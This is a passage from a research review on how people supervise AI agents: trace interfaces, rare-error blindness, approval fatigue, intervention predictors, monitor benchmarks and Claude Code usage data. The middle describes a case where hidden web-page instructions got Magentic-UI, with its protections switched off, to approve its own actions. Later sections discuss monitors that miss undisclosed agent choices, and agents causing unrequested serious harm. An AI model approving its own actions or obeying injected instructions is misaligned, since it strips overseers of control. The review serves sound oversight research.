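The third study was a fairer comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the supporting text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants. The agent ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the second study's.

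Accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary trace and 77 percent with the new interface. Readers can work out the counts behind these figures from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

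The hit rate was 54 percent with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface seems to have helped people find errors faster, but the 95 percent interval for that effect includes zero.

The increase in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to check it again. However, the estimate of that increase is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its interval barely excludes zero. The row of green ticks may have contributed to the increase. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete. A real product that relied on the agent's account would show the same incorrect ticks.

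A study with 12 people can show that a problem exists, such as an experienced user missing a ticket price the agent invented, but it is too small to rank designs reliably. With 13 of 24 errors caught, the true share that people catch could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 72 percent, so either interface might be considerably better than the other. Participants could also freely use a browser, and many checked the answers by doing the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would matter to users who don't want to repeat the work.

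### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The aquarium's website made the agent's task difficult by accident, but other websites are designed to mislead, for example with a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one such trick each. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings of its work. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

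According to the paper, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks. But its detailed results show an improvement in 10 tasks, a tie at 100 percent in four, and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are rough.

The agent was probably responsible for some of this success. When Operator worked without a supervisor in an earlier part of the study, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The following figures average the published rates over these two groups of tasks.

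| Tasks | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in which Operator alone avoided the trick | 90% | 98% |
| 5 in which Operator alone stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings resembled those earlier runs, supervisors in the first group mostly watched an agent already doing the right thing. The second group tests their judgement better, because the agent left the decision to them. They did better there than people working alone, but still fell for nearly half the tricks. For instance, only a third avoided a website that hid relevant information, and only a quarter avoided registering for an account they didn't need.

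Supervisors often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the trick, even if the supervisor never identified it. Stopping prevents harm but leaves the purchase or post unfinished, and they don't report how often supervisors stopped a harmless run.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then realised on returning to the website that they might be too small. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of supervised tasks and 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but people did not notice more when supervising, even though they only had to watch.

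The evidence that supervising took effort comes from the interviews, in which eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its moving screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had chosen something. The researchers suggest putting the agent's explanation on the web page. They also recommend telling the user which options the agent considered and which parts of the page it read, so that a person asked to confirm a purchase has information to check it against.

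### Why people miss rare errors

Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, but errors are much rarer among the individual steps of a good agent's work. Psychologists have found that people often miss things they rarely encounter. This line of research began with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in 50 percent of the images, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

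Experts also have difficulty finding problems that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers there, compared with 30 percent of the same cancers in ordinary work, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The scans were identical, so the images can't explain the difference, though a special session may also make people more careful.

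People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. Players of a phone game about screening luggage found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

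Signal detection helps to explain what changes. Besides d′, the ability to tell wrong items from right ones, it describes a reviewer's criterion c, which is how much evidence they demand before they call something wrong:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false refusal rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the inverse of the function z and gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. With a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion (c) of 0, a reviewer catches 84 percent of errors and refuses 16 percent of correct steps. If c rises to 1, the reviewer can still distinguish errors from correct steps equally well, but catches only 50 percent of errors and refuses 2 percent of correct steps.

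*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average is probably too high.

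The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, which may lead them to expect no target. A person supervising an agent could similarly come to expect no errors after approving many steps without visible trouble.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Understanding how serious a missed error is might help a person who demands too much evidence, but someone whose mind has wandered needs a break or fewer reviews.

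Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches, with modest success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which neither searching in pairs nor being forced to respond more slowly helped. Only short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

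Some researchers recommend planting known errors among the items to review, to measure how well people oversee agents. This might also train reviewers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same type as the ones people later had to find. If a company plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at finding those but not duplicate payments. According to the title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection in breast screening compared with having two people read each scan.

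Most of these experiments asked people to find an object they could recognise in a picture. An agent's error may have no typical appearance, and recognising it may require knowledge of the task. This gives reviewers more ways to miss an error, but the percentages from luggage and breast scans don't apply directly to agents.

### Warnings and permission screens

Reviewers who rarely meet an error usually have to look at many harmless items, as computer users do with warnings and permission screens. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3 percent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean, so attention alone would not have given most users the knowledge to use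 the screen.

People do heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33 percent of warnings about insecure connections in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

The study compared browsers in everyday use, so the people and the websites they visited differed as well as the warnings. Continuing isn't always a mistake, because a warning can be a false alarm. Even so, the large differences suggest that how a warning looks and when it appears affect what people do. This fits the finding by Vance and colleagues that attention declines more slowly when warnings change their appearance. A single figure for how often people click through warnings is therefore nearly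 useless for predicting how they will treat an agent's requests.

### Splitting code changes and ordering files

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested whether code changes are easier to review in smaller pieces. In the study, 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small computer game, with three planted defects. Half received everything in one pull request, which is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes for others to check. The others received the same changes in two pull requests, one for a new feature and one for a reorganisation of existing code.

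| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 s | 802 s |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. The only significant difference was that reviewers of the split change raised fewer false alarms. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined change complained that a method served only a single class, although other classes also used it. Reviewers may find it easier to see why code is there when each piece has one purpose. For an agent's user, fewer false alarms would mean fewer needless refusals. But with 14 reviewers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in the number of defects found.

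The order in which people see the pieces also matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review five files without telling them that two contained defects. The first and last files each had one defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

One defect was a condition that left out one case, so some customers missed a discount. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61 percent), compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The other defect was a missing command that led to a wrong shipping charge. When its file came first, 52 percent of people found it, compared with 43 percent when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

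After learning where the defects were, 73 percent of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found the missing case. But nearly two thirds of the 1,355 developers surveyed for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) worried that the usual alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. People may recognise that order can affect reviews in general and still not notice when it affects their own.

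Reviewers' comments in real projects show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files near the top received more comments. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) reports the same result for a large commercial project.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for consequences of file order in 330,343 pull requests. Of the files listed first, 56.7 percent were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60 percent. Yet files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This makes the number of comments a poor measure of how well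 someone has checked the code, though it doesn't prove that commenting is useless, because complicated files may attract both comments and bugs.

In the same records, pull requests with around ten files had a lower rate of later bug fixes than smaller or larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context. Another possible explanation is that programmers make small changes to code that was already causing trouble.

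AI reviewers can now find many of the bugs that people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64 percent of those found only afterwards. Combining human and AI findings would catch 82 percent of all the bugs, compared with 72 percent for the AI alone. This suggests that people notice some things the AI misses. The AI also did worse on large industrial projects.

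People may also question an agent's code less than a colleague's. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on code written by people sought or offered an understanding of the code, compared with 17 percent of their comments on code written by agents. Reviewers might find the agents' code clearer, or they might not expect a useful answer from an agent.

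### What smaller units change

Showing reviewers less at a time can make them look at places they would otherwise skip. Radiologists inspect only about half of a breast scan before deciding that it shows no cancer, according to research cited in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*. That paper found that showing an image in segments, one after another, improved accuracy. Reviewers may similarly check a form more carefully when it is shown by itself than when it appears on page six of a trace.

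But smaller units also make errors rarer (one step in fifty but one finished run in three in the 20-step model), which can cancel this benefit. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should set their criterion at

c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′,

where p is the share of items that are wrong. With a d′ of 2, such a reviewer would catch 74 percent of the faulty runs but only 17 percent of the faulty steps. To catch 74 percent of the steps as well, they would need a d′ of about 3.5, which means that a step would have to be much easier to judge than a whole run. That may be true of a wrong birth date, but hardly of a badly timed flight.

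Real reviewers probably don't shift this far. People in Wolfe's experiment missed 30 percent of the rare targets, but the rule predicts they would have missed about half if they were unbiased when targets were common. The calculation also treats a missed error and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, the criterion becomes ln((1 − p)/(20p))/d′, and the reviewer should catch 71 percent of the faulty steps while making one or two needless refusals per run. Fine-grained review therefore suits a payment or a deletion better than a scroll or a search, even if the reviewer judges them all equally well.

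Changing how much people review at once doesn't help if the decisive fact isn't on the screen. A person reviewing the aquarium calculation step by step would still need to learn that the agent had guessed a price. That information can appear beside a single step or in a summary of the whole run, so whether to show assumptions is a separate choice from how much to review at once. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study praised being shown the assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One said they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

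The unchanged hit rate in the third study is a reason not to expect too much from such a list. A reviewer has to read it, recognise which assumption matters and check that assumption against something other than the agent's own account. The list also has to be complete, and some participants became suspicious when it contained few assumptions or none. For the traveller's flight to Lisbon, "fare selected: 240 euros" gives her almost nothing to check. She could check more with "240 euros, hand luggage only; conference opening time not found", because she knows what she plans to pack and can look up the opening time.

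## Choosing which steps to show: simulated users and trained predictors

A note such as "conference opening time not found" helps the traveller only if she reads it, and she won't read one for each of a hundred actions. The few steps she looks at closely have to be chosen by a fixed rule, the agent itself, or a separate model that predicts when a person should step in. Each would choose different steps in the Lisbon booking.

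| What chooses | Instruction | Likely to reach the traveller | Likely to pass her by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Ask before any payment | The payment | A poor choice of flight at step three |
| The agent | Ask when stuck | A website that won't load | A wrong birth date that the agent takes to be right |
| A trained predictor | Ask where users usually step in | The choice of fare | Mistakes that users usually overlook |

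Rules usually flag actions that are irreversible, expensive or visible to outsiders. Magentic-UI has a guard for irreversible actions and also lets users list the websites the agent may visit. The agent has to ask before opening any other site. Rules like these are predictable, but they flag actions by type, regardless of whether the action is right.

The agent also has to be unable to operate the approval controls itself. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, such as web pages with hidden instructions, and none worked against the default protections. When they switched the protections off in a development version, hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

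### An agent that could ask for help

In spring 2025, Mozannar and colleagues measured how much occasional help might improve an agent's performance. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Answering the questions can require web searches, files and calculations. A language model without tools played the user. It commented on the agent's plan, replied when the agent asked for help, and gave a final answer if the agent produced none.

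| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests per such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | | |
| A smarter model than the agent's | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| The agent's own model, with a person's written solution | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

In the last row, accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points, but the agent asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the requests would account for less than half of the gain.

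Some of it probably came from the comments on the plan, and some from the final answers. The written solution often contained the correct answer, which the researchers told the simulated user not to reveal. The simulated user revealed the answer in only 6 percent of tasks where the agent produced an answer. But the agent relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, and a real user who already had the answer would not need an agent.

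The experiment therefore shows that a well-informed helper can improve an agent's results, but not that the agent asks for help when it needs it. With the better-informed helper, 48.1 percent of answers were still wrong, so in at least 38 percent of tasks the agent was wrong and never asked for help. Its instructions encouraged this by telling it to try everything else first.

Mozannar and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users can also misread a question, ignore it or not know the answer, so the figure could equally be too high.

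They also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions as the aquarium task described earlier. The participants gave it a good usability score (74.58 out of 100), but only five wanted to use it frequently. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, for example about their budget for a restaurant. A single setting for how often to ask would therefore annoy some users and give others too little say. Four wanted another option besides approving and refusing.

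### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulated users are common in tests of agents because they are cheap and always available. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how closely simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight. In their study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks.

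Models simulating users were more cooperative than people and gave more complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated users tended to change course without objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The best model scored 76.0 on a 0–100 index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic users.

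An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer in shopping tasks from τ-bench. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Simulation can also make an agent look worse or better than it is. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs each and then compared those same runs with the results from people.

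In both studies, people played customers, not supervisors, so neither measured how attention fades over a long session. Simulated users can't show this either, because a language model processes the whole request every time, has no other work to do, and doesn't get bored after 50 harmless requests. Researchers could program it to overlook half of the errors, but the experiment would then only reproduce the hit rate they had chosen. Simulated users can help test whether an agent asks useful questions when the user answers them properly, but testing whether a tired person would answer them properly requires real people.

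### Predicting when people step in

Records of real supervision at least partly avoid this problem. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each carried out 20 tasks with a web agent that ran in their own browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over.

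Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to free the agent when it kept repeating the same steps, and to operate menus that the agent couldn't handle. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste.

The researchers described each person's habits with four measures. To illustrate them, suppose the Lisbon booking takes 40 actions. The traveller takes over for actions 20 to 22 to correct the birth date, hands control back, and carries out actions 39 and 40 herself to pay.

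| Measure | Definition | Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions ÷ all actions | 2/40 = 0.05 |
| Intensity | Human actions ÷ agent actions | 5/35 ≈ 0.14 |
| Position | Average place of the human actions in the run, from 0 (start) to 1 (end) | 0.71 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Guo and colleagues used these measures to sort the participants into four types. "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in. "Takeover" users also stepped in rarely, usually late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and took turns with the agent, while "collaborative" users made short, early corrections and gave control back. The types are convenient descriptions, but the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so a study of 20 people can't establish that there are exactly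 four.

The researchers then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. They left out the hands-off users, who gave the models no interventions to learn from. People had stepped in at 37 of the 251 test steps. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Predictor | Interventions anticipated (of 37) | Needless questions (of 214) | Steps judged correctly |
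|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, which it calls percent. Before training, Gemma would have asked at nearly every step. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a model that never asks. The trained model is still more useful than one that never asks, since half of its 16 questions came when the person did step in, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini anticipated many more without special training, but it also asked 74 needless questions.

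Guo and colleagues also built a predictor into the web agent so that it asked only when it expected the user to step in. Sixteen people, four of whom had taken part before, tried this version and rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the old one. The researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, and they compared opinions rather than finished tasks or missed errors. The higher ratings may simply mean that people liked being interrupted less.

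Even a perfect predictor of this kind would repeat its users' mistakes. Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 actions are wrong, and a user corrects four of them and needlessly interrupts six correct ones. A perfect predictor would flag those 10 actions for review and miss the six errors the user overlooked. If it had learned from a user who never intervened, it would flag nothing, however bad the agent's work was.

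The user's behaviour is a better guide when the right choice depends on what the user wants. If people often take over to choose a brand of toothpaste, the agent should probably ask about the brand. But if they rarely take over to correct a date, they may have checked the dates and found them right, or they may not have looked.

These predictions also go out of date. The participants were supervising an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and some of their interventions made up for its trouble with menus. A predictor trained on those interventions may flag menu steps that a newer agent handles easily and miss the mistakes that agent still makes.

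### Which mistakes are worth an interruption

Another approach is to learn from what happened after each action instead of from what users did. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Intervene, a dataset of 6,923 proposed actions from records of coding agents, each with one of three labels. "Allow" lets the action run. "Redirect" blocks it and sends the agent advice so that it proposes another. "Hard-pause" stops the agent until a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference.

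Many imperfect actions should get the label "allow". GPT-5.5 assigned the labels with the recorded outcome in view, and the researchers' guidelines had it consider three questions:

- Does the problem seriously threaten the task, or is the action merely clumsy?
- Has the agent already noticed the problem and begun a reasonable repair?
- What specific loss would an interruption prevent, or what obstacle would it remove?

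Interrupting an agent would gain nothing if it has only searched the same folder twice, but may save the task if it is about to report success after overlooking a failed test. Human reviewers rejected 570 of the 2,252 proposed interventions (25.3 percent), often because the agent was already recovering. They concentrated on these proposals, so they may have missed dangerous actions labelled "allow". The labels are also judgements made in hindsight, and nobody ran the same task with and without each interruption to compare the results.

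When the predictor is in use, it can't know the outcome. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" model with access to what happened next, and then trained a small "student" model, HiSentinel, to reach similar judgements from only the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action. An agent that asks for help only when something visibly fails will often ask too late. In an analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite, failed runs were typically beyond recovery around step 12, about four steps before the first visible failure.

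HiSentinel raised the number of software tasks that one coding agent solved from 15 to 22 out of 50 (30 to 44 percent). With it, the agent solved eight tasks it had failed without it, and failed one it had solved. If HiSentinel had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, the success rate rose only from 60 to 66 percent.

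The exact size of the gain is uncertain. In another run, HiSentinel reused stored calculations to save time, and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. On 896 identical inputs, reusing the calculations had changed only 13 decisions. If so few changes can accompany a loss of four tasks, the gain of seven may be partly due to luck.

Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Two other versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more actions that needed intervention, and the agent solved only 34 and 36 percent of the tasks with them. The researchers suggest that a coding agent can often recognise needless advice and carry on, while a missed error goes uncorrected. False alarms matter more when they go to a person, because each one uses up some of the attention that selecting steps is supposed to save.

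No people supervised these runs. Most of the method is automated correction, and when HiSentinel did pause for a human, a language model with the full task description answered instead. HiSentinel was also less accurate on unfamiliar material. In a separate collection of failed coding runs, it identified the exact step of the decisive error in 9.8 percent of cases and came within one step in 15.7 percent.

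### Choices the agent did not mention

Some of the decisions a user would most want to see are not mistakes at all. An agent analysing a survey might drop all incomplete answers, which can be reasonable but changes whom the results describe. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether a monitor, a language model that reads an agent's work, can find such choices and point to the evidence. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

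- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's description. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer did what its description said but still passed its existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision that the user was about to object to.

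FeedbackTrace is the closest to everyday supervision, and it was hard for eight models from 2026. When they read the original record, they scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the monitor's finding matched the user's objection.

Sun and colleagues then arranged the record into a graph that groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, and links related activities. This raised most scores, but the best was still only 0.52. In another test, three of the models had to classify each of 100 conversations by whether it contained anything the user should know about. Half of the conversations did.

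| Monitor | Original record: hit rate / false alarms | d′ | Graph: hit rate / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 0.11 | 94% / 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 0.25 | 58% / 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 0.26 | 54% / 16% | 1.09 |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the conversations that contained something worth reporting, but it raised the alarm almost as often when there was nothing to report. GLM-5.3 with the graph was the best at distinguishing between the two. But if only 5 in 100 conversations contained something worth reporting, it would flag about 18 of the 100, and only about 3 of those alarms would be justified.

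Giving the monitors more evidence would not fix most of the failures. When the researchers traced the input to three monitors, they found that it included the relevant events in every FeedbackTrace failure. The monitors failed to identify the decision as important, much like the people who read an agent's trace and still accepted a wrong answer.

The user's later objection is also an incomplete standard, because users object only to what they notice. SilentSwap fills this gap because the researchers know every change they planted.

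Five further cases show what a good disclosure could achieve. Sun and colleagues gave Codex research tasks based on documented problems, with and without a review procedure built on the graph. In one task, extra training data raised a program's accuracy from 71.67 to 75 percent. Without the review, Codex adopted the extra data and reported the gain. With the review, it found that 8 of the 80 added examples came from altered copies of the test data, told the user, and kept the original version. Each task was run only once under each condition and was chosen because it contained a known problem, so the cases can't show how often the review would help or interrupt unnecessarily.

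### What the person never sees

A reviewer can't catch an error that the selector passes over, so the share of errors caught is

share caught = r × h,

where r is the share of errors that the selector shows the person and h is the person's hit rate on what they see. Suppose a reviewer who looks at everything catches 45 percent of errors. A selector that shows 60 percent of them, to a person who now has time to catch 80 percent of what they see, gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent. This is hardly an improvement in safety, though it takes far less work. If the selector shows only 22 percent of the errors, even a perfect reviewer can't catch more than 22 percent.

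People may also look less carefully at the steps they aren't shown once they believe a selector is picking out the ones that need review. One participant in the Magentic-UI study felt confident leaving several tasks to run because "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented". That confidence is justified only if the safeguards stop the agent at the right steps, and users can't tell whether they do from the requests they receive.

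To find out what a selector misses, someone has to check a random sample of the steps it did not show. If 10 of 1,000 unshown steps are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain one error on average, and about a third of samples will contain none. A company can pool samples from thousands of users, but a traveller with one booking can't learn much this way.

She can still rely on a fixed stop before payment, which shows her the birth date whether or not a predictor would flag it as likely wrong.

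## What people do with plan and action reviews in everyday use

A fixed stop before payment protects the traveller only if she leaves it on and reads what it shows. Usage records from Claude Code suggest that many people do neither. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, so the agent acts without asking.

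### Whether people read plans more carefully than actions

Anthropic takes these figures as a sign that users look harder at plans. This is plausible, because a plan arrives while the user is still thinking about what they want, and rejecting it wastes almost no work. But the rejection rates alone are weak evidence for it. The share of requests a person refuses is

refusal rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f,

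where p is the share of requests they ought to refuse, h is their hit rate and f is their false refusal rate. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are unwanted. A reviewer who catches all of them and needlessly refuses 2 percent of the rest refuses 3 percent in total, and so does someone who refuses 3 percent of requests at random. The better evidence of inattention is the experiment in which testers refused only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands.

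A plan also covers far more work than a single action. If a person refuses each request with a probability of 3 percent, the chance of at least one refusal in a session with n requests is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

If refusals were independent, the chance of at least one would be 39 percent in a task with 16 requests, the same as the rejection rate for plans, and 95 percent in a task with 100. Refusals probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower these figures. Even so, people may object to actions about as often per task as they object to plans.

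Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake, because they prefer a different method, remember a requirement or want more detail. One task can produce several rejections. If every task ended with an accepted plan, a rejection rate of 39 percent would mean about two rejected plans for every three accepted ones, and a few demanding users could account for many of the rejections. In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted faulty plans. To find out whether users scrutinize plans more closely than actions, researchers would have to plant errors in both and compare how often the same users catch the errors and how often they refuse correct plans and actions.

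The 97 percent also leaves out actions that people approved in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission request. Some of these rules allow much more than they seem to. A rule that allows every Python command, for instance, allows nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Apart from such rules, 62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a command or had used the mode without checks.

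### Harm in sessions that people approved by hand

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, its automatic review, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

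These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so manual approval would be slightly safer. The same would be true whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, and neither figure includes harm that its systems failed to flag.

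Users also chose their own mode. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. But auto mode suits long sessions, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage. The comparison is therefore some evidence for automatic review, but it doesn't measure how much harm a given user would avoid by switching.

### How supervision changes with experience

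People approve fewer actions individually as they get used to the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

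Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving actions beforehand. Part of the increase in interruptions may arise simply because users who aren't asked for approval can't object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. Interruptions would then rise even if users objected no more often than before. In addition, people who dislike the agent stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group differs from the beginners in more than experience.

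Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied a correction or missing technical information. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The records don't show how often an interruption came in time to prevent damage.

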